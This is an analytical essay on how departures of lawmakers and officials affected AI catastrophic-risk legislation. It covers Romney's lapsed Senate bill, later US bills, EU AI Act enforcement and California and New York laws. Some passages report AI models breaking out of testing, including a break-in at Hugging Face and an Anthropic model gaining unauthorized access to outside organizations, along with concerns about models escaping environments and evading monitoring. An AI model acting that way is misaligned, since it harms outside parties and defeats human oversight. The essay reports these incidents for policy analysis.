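Romney introduced his bill 15 days before the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. To become law in that time, it would have needed approval from the Commerce Committee, probably 60 votes on the Senate floor, a majority in the House and Biden's signature. Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends. A sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, where it gets a new number and starts over in committee. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), a record kept by the American Institute of Physics, lists no action on the bill after its introduction. AGORA's entry for the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* marks it as defunct.

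The sponsors must have known this. Romney called the bill a "starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration, and Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a bipartisan "launchpad for action next Congress". They had some reason to think so, because a bill, unlike a framework, has to define a covered model, specify who decides and set the penalties, and anybody can copy those provisions. Moran said that the sponsors had taken comments from the technology industry and others since April, so the text showed what two Republicans, two Democrats and an independent could accept after hearing the objections. Introducing the bill also put the sponsors on record as supporting a power to block AI models, which is a firmer commitment than a letter.

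The bill could serve as a starting point for later legislation only if someone planned to take it up. The sponsors spent eight months turning four pages of ideas into a bill, and when they finished, Romney, who led the effort, had two weeks left in office. If they had introduced it in the summer of 2024, he could have sought a hearing or tried to attach parts of it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

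Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced another AI bill in 2024, the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would have given the government's AI testing center a basis in law and had it write voluntary standards. The Commerce Committee approved the bill, but some Republicans, including Ted Cruz of Texas, kept it out of the defense bill. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* reported in 2026 that Young and Cantwell were introducing it again. It was milder than the extreme-risk bill and had broad industry support, which made it easier to revive, and both its lead sponsors were still in the Senate.

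### The people who could have carried it on

All four of Romney's co-sponsors kept their seats. Moran was the obvious choice to take over the bill. He was a Republican, and his party was about to take the majority. He also sat on the Commerce Committee, which had received the bill. Reed was the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. Hassan had chaired the subcommittee that held the September 2023 hearing, and Romney had been its senior Republican.

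King had the most relevant experience, as co-chair of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which was set up to devise a national strategy for cyber defense. According to *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024), from the Office of Senator King, dozens of the commission's recommendations had become law since 2019, including the creation of a national cyber director. The commission had staff and members whose job was to press its proposals from one Congress to the next, but nobody had that job for Romney's framework.

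None of the four appears to have reintroduced the bill, or a recognizable part of it, in the next Congress. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes bipartisan AI proposals circulating in September 2026, all from other members.

Romney's four cosponsors had practical reasons not to reintroduce the bill after he left. Trump revoked Biden's AI order within three weeks of Romney's departure, and his commerce secretary soon dropped the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing center. The bill would have created an "AI Safety Review Office" in the Commerce Department, so reintroducing it would have set Moran against a president of his own party. The other three were in the minority and could not schedule a hearing, and Cruz, who favored light regulation, had become chair of the Commerce Committee. Romney would have faced the same obstacles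 if he had stayed, and his two votes to convict Trump at impeachment trials would have made him an awkward advocate. Still, members often introduce bills that have no immediate chance of passing so that a text is ready when the political mood changes. It changed in the summer of 2026, a year and a half after Romney's bill died.

Utah's voters chose John Curtis, a Republican member of the House, to succeed Romney. His seat on the Commerce Committee, where Romney did not serve, puts him in a better position to work on AI risk. His main work on algorithms has concerned social media. In November 2025 he and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed the Algorithm Accountability Act, which would make large platforms liable when their recommendation systems foreseeably contribute to injury or death. The bill does not address weapons or loss of control of a frontier model. Curtis has not been a lead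 sponsor or negotiator of any of the main catastrophic-risk proposals of 2025 and 2026.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had championed the subject before Romney's framework existed, were the first to return to it. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, the bill centers on a program at the Energy Department, one of the four overseers that Romney's group had suggested. The department would test advanced AI systems for the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control and foreign adversaries using a system as a weapon, but also serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labor market.

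Developers would have to take part in the testing program before releasing an advanced system, or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. Those that took part could release their systems whatever the tests found. The department would recommend permanent rules to Congress but could not itself keep a dangerous model off the market. In this respect the bill is less strict than Romney's and the licensing plan that Hawley and Blumenthal published in 2023. It also covers a much wider range of risks, which is a drawback because a physicist who can judge whether a model helps with a nuclear weapon has no special skill in judging its effect on wages. The bill would not preempt state law.

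The Senate sent the bill to Cruz's committee. A year later, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote, according to Solender. They argued that recent incidents had removed any doubt about what AI agents could do to computer networks, and that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

### Obernolte and Trahan's bill in the House

The most detailed proposal came from the House, where Romney's group had no members. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered education, jobs and research as well as catastrophic risk. In July they followed it with a bill devoted to frontier models, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

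The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as California's law, covering both loss of control and misuse. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a plan for managing these risks, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also be assessed by independent organizations licensed by the Commerce Department. This would be a real advance on California's law, which requires no outside audit.

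The assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Its expected loss is $10 billion, so it would pass a simple comparison of expected values, but an assessor who gave extra weight to the worst outcome might reject it. The definition does not specify which method to use, and it allows gains for a company's customers to offset dangers to people who never use the product.

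Romney's influence on the FRONTIER Act is hard to find. Both bills use the 10^26 threshold and give the work to an under secretary of commerce, but the threshold came from Biden and the FRONTIER Act's definition of risk came from California. An administration could also control the FRONTIER Act's under secretary more easily, because the commerce secretary would appoint that official without a Senate vote. The department went through two directors of its testing center in 2026 under a similar arrangement.

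The June draft set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). It also proposed a three-year preemption of state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not of laws on their use or deployment. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

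The draft's preemption clause drew most of the criticism. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, said the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". NetChoice, an industry association, objected instead to the audits and data sharing. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but argued that Congress should pass it only with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

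LawAI's position is the most persuasive. One national standard that required audits would protect more people than three state laws without audits, as long as the Commerce Department enforced it. But if a later commerce secretary lost interest, states could not step in until the three years ended.

### Talks in the Senate

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone within the decade. Days later Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that Republican majority leader John Thune, Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill, the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. None of the three had championed catastrophic-risk policy in 2024. In 2025 Cruz had tried to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove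 his provision from a budget bill.

According to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, the negotiators' draft would impose a duty of care on developers and let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test models directly, which Romney's bill had not clearly allowed. The negotiators were discussing a power to block the release of unsafe models, which companies could challenge in federal court. In return, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

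The negotiators had not agreed on which risks to cover. Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats, a shorter list than Romney's, while Klobuchar referred to the greatest risks in general. They also disagreed about who would run the tests (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Trump said existing law already gave the government enough power, which suggested he would not sign a new one. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that his committee could take up a bill only after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

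| Proposal | Risks covered | Enforcement | State laws | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney and co-sponsors, December 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Commerce Department could forbid release; prison and daily fines | No preemption | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025 | Loss of control, weaponization, and harm to liberties, competition and jobs | No release without taking part in tests; daily fines | No preemption | Not enacted |
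| Obernolte and Trahan, June and July 2026 | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, evasion of control | Published plans and outside audits; June draft set $1 million per violation | June draft preempted laws on model development for three years | Not enacted |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, September 2026 | Catastrophic risks, exact list in dispute | Duty of care, government auditors, possible power to block release | Preemption for certain risks | No enacted law from the talks |

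Romney's bill left state laws alone partly because, in December 2024, no state had a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. By the summer of 2026 there were three such laws, and companies that wanted relief from them had a reason to accept a federal statute. Preemption therefore gave Republicans like Cruz something to gain from a safety bill, which Romney had been unable to offer.

### Who leaves in January 2027

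The surviving proposals will lapse, as Romney's did, unless they pass before this Congress closes on 3 January 2027. By late November, Senate Democrats were discussing AI rules for the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Unlike Romney, the sponsors of the surviving proposals can reintroduce them on the first day of that Congress, because Blumenthal's and Thune's terms run until January 2029 and Hawley's and Cruz's until January 2031. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the agenda, however, because Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, as Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*.

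Of the bill's sponsors, Klobuchar is the least certain to stay in the Senate. She entered the 2026 race for governor of Minnesota, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, entered the race in Tennessee. Blackburn was an original co-sponsor of Young and Cantwell's bill. She had spent much of 2026 on a large package of AI legislation, which IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* links to her long campaign for a children's online safety law. She is not a champion of catastrophic-risk policy, but Cruz had reportedly come to support her package, so her departure would also affect what a new AI bill contains.

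Both women have Senate terms that run until January 2031, and neither had to resign to run. A senator who becomes governor must give up the seat, so colleagues can see the departure coming for months, as with a retirement. But Minnesota and Tennessee both let the governor fill a vacant Senate seat until an election, so a senator who resigns on taking office as governor, unlike one who retires, can appoint her own replacement. Jon Corzine did this in New Jersey in 2006, when he chose Robert Menendez. Klobuchar could look for someone willing to continue the talks with Cruz. As governor, though, she would also have to enforce Minnesota's laws, and the bill she had been negotiating would limit what states could do about AI.

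## End of a parliamentary mandate: Tudorache and the European Union

Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, helped negotiate the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Unlike Romney, he left office after his legislation had passed. The EU published the Act in its Official Journal on 12 July 2024, three days before his mandate ended.

The Act had already passed, so nobody had to reintroduce it, but almost none of it applied yet. Companies could lobby for delays, legislators could amend it, and the European Commission would have to decide how firmly to enforce it. Tudorache's departure is therefore a test of whether a law on AI catastrophic risk still needs a champion after it passes.

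### An early convert

Tudorache, a former interior minister, became interested in AI in 2015, when he read *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that humans might be unable to control a machine much more intelligent than they are. Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU’s regulation of AI*, which summarizes his interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that the book made him see both the potential and the dangers of AI. He entered the European Parliament in 2019 hoping to work on AI regulation, whereas most of the other champions took up the subject only after ChatGPT was released. He chaired the Parliament's special committee on AI before becoming co-rapporteur.

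The Act deals with catastrophic risk in its chapter on general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its risks. The preamble lists weapons development and loss of control among these risks. The developer must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model from theft. Developers do not need a license, but the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market.

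### Why Tudorache did not return

Tudorache did not stand in the June 2024 election and was one of eleven sitting Romanian members who were not on any party's list, according to Spotmedia. He told MIT Technology Review that he had no regrets about his work on the Act, so he may have been ready to leave, but his party could not have kept him in Parliament anyway.

Tudorache had won his seat in 2019 on the joint list of two parties, USR and PLUS, which took 22% of the Romanian vote, according to bne IntelliNews. In 2022 Dacian Cioloș, a former prime minister, broke away and founded a new party, REPER. Tudorache and three other members of the European Parliament joined him. Cioloș headed REPER's list in 2024 and conceded that its chances did not look great, according to Bursa's *Dacian Cioloş, head of the list of Reper for the European Parliament* (2024).

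Romanians vote for a party's list and cannot change the order of its candidates. The country is a single constituency with 33 seats, and a party needs 5% of the vote to win any, according to a European Parliament factsheet (2024). REPER received 3.74%, according to Electoral Geography's *Румыния. Выборы в Европарламент 2024*, and won no seats.

Without the threshold, REPER would have won one seat, but it would have gone to Cioloș, the first name on the list, rather than to Tudorache. Officials divide each list's vote by one, two, three and so on, and give the seats to the highest results. In European Parliament's *Results by national party* (2024), the nationalist AUR alliance has 14.93% of the vote and six seats. AUR won its sixth seat with a result of 14.93 ÷ 6, or 2.49%, the lowest that won a seat. REPER's 3.74% was higher.

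The end of Tudorache's mandate had little to do with AI. His prospects depended on a split in a Romanian liberal party two years earlier, and even a famous law could have helped him only by persuading Romanians to vote for REPER. His co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, kept his seat in an election that replaced about half the Parliament. Benifei belonged to Italy's Democratic Party, which won about 24% of the vote, and Italian voters can also choose individual candidates from a list.

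### Breton and the other departures

France had nominated Thierry Breton, the commissioner who had pushed the Act through, for a second term, but he resigned on 16 September 2024. The quarrel was about his relations with Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, not about AI. In his resignation letter he accused her of asking France, for personal reasons, to withdraw his name in exchange for a bigger portfolio. France nominated Stéphane Séjourné instead.

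Breton was more willing than most commissioners to confront American technology companies in public, which is useful when enforcing a law against them. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, left when its term ended that autumn. Gabriele Mazzini, who had led the drafting of the original proposal, left the Commission the same year. Carme Artigas, the Spanish minister of state who had negotiated for the national governments, had stepped down within weeks of the political deal in December 2023.

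By the end of 2024, most of the people who had written or negotiated the Act had left their posts. Von der Leyen and Benifei stayed. Lucilla Sioli, who had run the Commission's AI policy for years, became the first director of the AI Office in June 2024. According to Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024), the French publication Contexte reported that month that Tudorache would run the office's new safety unit.

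### The successors

Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative, took over digital policy on 1 December 2024 as executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy. Her brief was both to enforce the AI Act and to help European companies catch up in AI. The ECA Journal (2026), the magazine of the EU's auditors, headlined its interview with her "I want this continent to become an AI Continent".

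Michael McNamara, an Irish member first elected in June 2024, came closest to replacing Tudorache in Parliament. He sits with the same liberal group, Renew Europe, and on the same civil liberties committee. He and Benifei chair a working group that monitors how the Commission carries out the Act. The group can question officials and complain in public, but it cannot give the AI Office orders.

Their first fight was over the code of practice, which explains how developers can meet the Act's general duties. Independent experts wrote it for the AI Office, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired one of the drafting groups. In March 2025 Benifei, Artigas and other negotiators of the Act wrote to Virkkunen to object that the latest draft made it optional to assess several risks, including those to fundamental rights.

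They won little. The AI Office published the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider other risks, such as those to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over them. This was a good result for catastrophic-risk policy, since the compulsory list included loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show the AI Office how they do so.

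### Delay for some rules and not others

A week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, along with its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and those rules took effect on 2 August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that Virkkunen still opposed delaying the Act in September, though she stressed that technical standards had to be ready.

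Two months later her own Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. It argued that companies could not comply with the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, without standards that did not yet exist. That was true, but the Commission had long known that the standards were missing, and it was also responding to pressure from industry and Washington. McNamara served as one of Parliament's two rapporteurs on the changes. National governments gave their final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

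| Part of the Act | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2025 | Published July 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Applied on time |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Began on time |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Rules for AI in regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

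The Commission had also announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a separate proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. That was a loss, because the threat of damages gives developers a reason to be careful even when no regulator is watching.

### Enforcement from 2 August 2026

For the first year, the developers' duties were binding, but the AI Office could not punish anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher (Munteanu, 2026, *AI Act impune deja transparență firmelor*). The maximum fine is therefore €600 million for a company with €20 billion in sales, and €15 million for any company with sales below €500 million.

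OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and Anthropic said that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. OpenAI notified the EU of its incident under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Tudorache's law thus gave Brussels a formal channel, which Britain lacked, for learning of such incidents.

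On 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to dozens of companies, and Virkkunen promised to take every step needed to make them comply (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

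OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin reports that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

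On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The investigations could fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Some lawyers think it does not. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials, and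 neither company planned to attack outsiders. The Commission's case would be stronger if the models involved were already on sale in Europe.

The lawyers' reading is plausible, and it would leave an odd gap. A developer would have to guard against loss of control in a model it sells, but the Act would not apply to an unreleased model that attacked a European hospital during a test. Unreleased models are often a company's most capable.

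Staffing is the other constraint. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society and two other advocacy groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them. These groups exist to press for stricter rules, but their complaint is fair. Forty people cannot independently test every frontier model, so the office will have to choose which declarations to check.

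### Whether the Act needed its author

The frontier rules and the power to enforce them took effect on the dates set in the Act, even though Tudorache, Breton, Vestager and Mazzini had all left their posts. In Britain, inaction was enough to stop Labour's AI bill, but opponents of the frontier rules in Brussels had to win over the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and most of the national governments.

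The Act also gave the job of overseeing it to some officials and experts, who don't need a seat in Parliament or a place on a party list. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. According to the Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October on loss of control, monitoring and AI that improves itself.

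In the Omnibus, on the other hand, legislators reopened the Act less than two years after it entered into force and delayed a large part of it. The departure of the Act's defenders does not explain the pattern of delays well. The rules Tudorache cared about most survived intact after he left. Benifei, whose chief concern was rights, stayed in Parliament and helped lead its monitoring group, yet the rules on hiring and credit were delayed by 16 months and rights became a secondary matter in the code. Von der Leyen, the champion who stayed, led the Commission that proposed the delay.

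The number of companies affected explains more than the presence of a champion does. The high-risk rules apply to banks, employers and manufacturers in every member state, who can all complain to their own governments, while the frontier rules apply to a few developers, most of them American. Virkkunen would also have found it hard to argue for less supervision of those developers in July 2026, when she was warning that advanced AI could produce in minutes or hours the kind of attack code that had cost more than €1 million on the grey market (Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*).

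A determined official matters more in enforcement, because the Act allows the Commission to fine companies but does not oblige it to. Four months after its powers began, the Commission was reportedly planning an investigation, which is quick by EU standards. But under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened its first formal case, against X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. At that pace, a decision on OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved will be long out of date. Trump has also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, so Virkkunen and von der Leyen must be willing to risk retaliation at each step toward a fine.

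The people who wrote the Act might be missed most on the research exemption. Legislators finished amending the Act in June 2026, weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so they missed the easiest chance to close the gap. Even if Tudorache had still been in Parliament, he could not have introduced a bill to close it, because only the Commission can propose EU laws of this kind. McNamara and Benifei can ask for an amendment, but Virkkunen and her colleagues would have to propose it.

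## Seeking higher office: state lawmakers and the 2026 US elections

Two state lawmakers who championed policy on AI catastrophic risk ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026, and both are leaving their legislatures, although only one won. Scott Wiener, who wrote two bills on catastrophic risk in the California Senate, was elected in November and will take his seat in January. He will move from a 40-member chamber where he had ten years of seniority to a 435-member chamber where he will have none. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier models, lost his primary in June.

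California lost at most two years of Wiener's work as a legislator because he ran for Congress. The state limits its legislators to 12 years, and he took office in December 2016, so he would have had to leave by the end of 2028 anyway.

### Newsom's veto and signature

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

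OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, even though Eshoo was herself a champion of policy on catastrophic AI risk. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker whose seat Wiener has now won, also opposed it.

The legislature passed SB 1047 anyway, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating models by size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His first argument has some merit, but the second has the same weakness as Britain's "point of use" policy, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous in any setting. Wiener had no realistic way around the veto, since California's legislature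 has not overridden one in more than 40 years.

Newsom then asked a group of academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice. Their June 2025 report favored making developers disclose more about their safety practices, and Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, around that idea. He kept the requirement to publish safety plans and added one to report serious incidents, but dropped the outside audits and the shutdown requirement. California Compute notes that Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after his veto.

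What happened in the year between the two decisions is good evidence that an individual sponsor can matter. Mitt Romney left the Senate as his bill lapsed, and none of his co-sponsors reintroduced it. Wiener's first bill failed more publicly, but he was still in office the following January, knew the governor's objections, and could drop the parts that Newsom would not accept.

### A freshman with a large agenda

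Wiener beat Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. Chan conceded the day after the election, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. Mission Local (2026) reported during the primary that Wiener, Chan and another candidate, Saikat Chakrabarti, had all called for AI regulation, and that Wiener wanted to make California's AI safety rules national.

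Wiener has since called for limits on AI development that go well beyond SB 53, which requires companies to publish their plans. On 3 December he told an audience in San Francisco that the new Congress should take "very strong action" on AI within its first 100 days (Lotz 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He wants to block recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) unless and until strong guardrails exist. He would also cap the computing power that companies may use for research and training, and steer it toward consumer products and safety research.

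Wiener told MIT Technology Review that he would seek a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). He also supports mandatory testing, audits, a kill switch and a strong federal regulator, and he cited a proposal from Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

Wiener's opponents criticized him for the more than $3 million that Public First Action, a nonprofit with substantial funding from Anthropic, spent supporting his campaign. According to Newsroom America, he replied that he had earned the group's support by getting AI regulation passed before any other American legislator. That is true of catastrophic risk but not of AI in general, since Colorado passed a law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024. A better answer to the critics is that his program would block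 AI self-improvement, which would constrain Anthropic as much as any other company. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford 2026) describes a November report in which the evaluator METR estimates that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic has doubled in a year, largely because AI is speeding up the company's own development.

It is much less certain whether Wiener can deliver any of it. Pho (2026) points out in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that he joins a majority that seems ready to regulate AI, but as a freshman. House leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and senior members hold the committee chairs. However, the most serious threat to SB 53 now comes from Washington, where several draft bills would preempt state laws on frontier models. Wiener opposes broad preemption and, unlike a state senator, he will be able to vote against it.

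### Bores and the RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. He took up the subject too late to be included in the list of champions in April 2024, but his record since then would meet the criteria.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, SB 53. The legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fined them up to $30 million for repeat violations. The final version dropped that ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Its deadline for reporting a safety incident is still stricter than SB 53's, at 72 hours instead of 15 days.

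By then Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. New York elects its whole Assembly every two years, on the same ballot as Congress, so he had to give up his seat to run. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect the next day.

The primary became the year's most expensive contest over AI. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favors light regulation and a single set of national rules, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, the network linked to Public First Action, spent about $15 million supporting Bores. He came second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member and a former aide to the retiring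 incumbent, Jerrold Nadler.

So the side that spent almost twice as much lost, though Bores might have won without the attacks on him. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence about whether supporting AI regulation hurts a candidate. Fortune (2026) reported that on election night he told the two big AI companies he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also rejected the idea that the super PACs had simply bought the result, or that it would scare later candidates away from the issue.

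In both the Manhattan and San Francisco races, the champion's main rivals also wanted AI regulation, so neither race tested whether voters would punish an official for championing it.

### Who is left to defend the state laws

Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Senate, is its most obvious defender after Bores leaves. According to the California State Senate, he, Wiener and Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen signed a letter calling for an agreement that would bind the leading AI companies and be verified by outside parties. Edly-Allen wrote the third state law, which Illinois passed in 2026 and which was the first in the country to require outside safety auditors. Of the four legislators who led the three laws, only Bores and Wiener are leaving their state posts.

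California has no equivalent of Gounardes, because Wiener wrote both its bills. Matt Haney, a San Francisco Democrat in the Assembly, is running for Wiener's state Senate seat and announced endorsements from 52 Assembly colleagues in October (Zhou, 2026, *Election Extra! Matt Haney gets started early for state senate bid*). Haney has worked mainly on housing and renters' rights. The Downballot, which tracks special elections, lists no date yet for the one to fill Wiener's seat, which could stay empty for several months of the 2027 session.

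The timing is awkward because SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law every year, starting in January 2027, and a legislator has to turn any recommendation into a bill. Adding outside audits, which Wiener dropped in 2025 and Illinois has since required, would also need a sponsor. The existing law does not depend on a sponsor, because the separately elected attorney general enforces it against developers.

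Newsom has reached California's two-term limit and leaves office in January 2027. His successor can sign or veto any change to SB 53, and could decide very differently on the same bill. New York's governor has a more direct role, because the governor appoints the head of the Department of Financial Services, which contains the office that will oversee developers. Hochul signed the RAISE Act but bargained for less than its sponsors wanted.

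Industry groups are also preparing for state races. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Meta-funded super PACs planned to spend $65 million on state-level candidates during the 2026 cycle, including in California and Illinois, and that Meta and Google set up a $10 million group called California Leads. A few million dollars has much more influence in a state Senate race than in a US Senate race, and a newly elected state senator may vote on whether to amend SB 53.

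### What the AI groups spent on Congress

Reported totals for AI money in the congressional elections differ by a factor of more than three, mostly because they count different things. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts independent expenditures, payments for advertising and other campaigning that groups must report to the Federal Election Commission. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) combines AI groups with the cryptocurrency industry's much larger groups.

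| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $23 million | Leading the Future and Public First in the Bores primary | Stan |
| $27 million | AI-linked spending on the same primary | Fortune |
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs, reports up to 6 November | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races | Stan, using White's tracker |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

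The figures are fairly consistent. Cryptocurrency groups spent $170 million of White's total, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The gap between $72.3 million and $79 million probably comes from late reports and differences in which groups were counted. In the Bores race, smaller allies of Public First may have spent the extra $4 million or so. One such ally is Dream NYC, whose donors include staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

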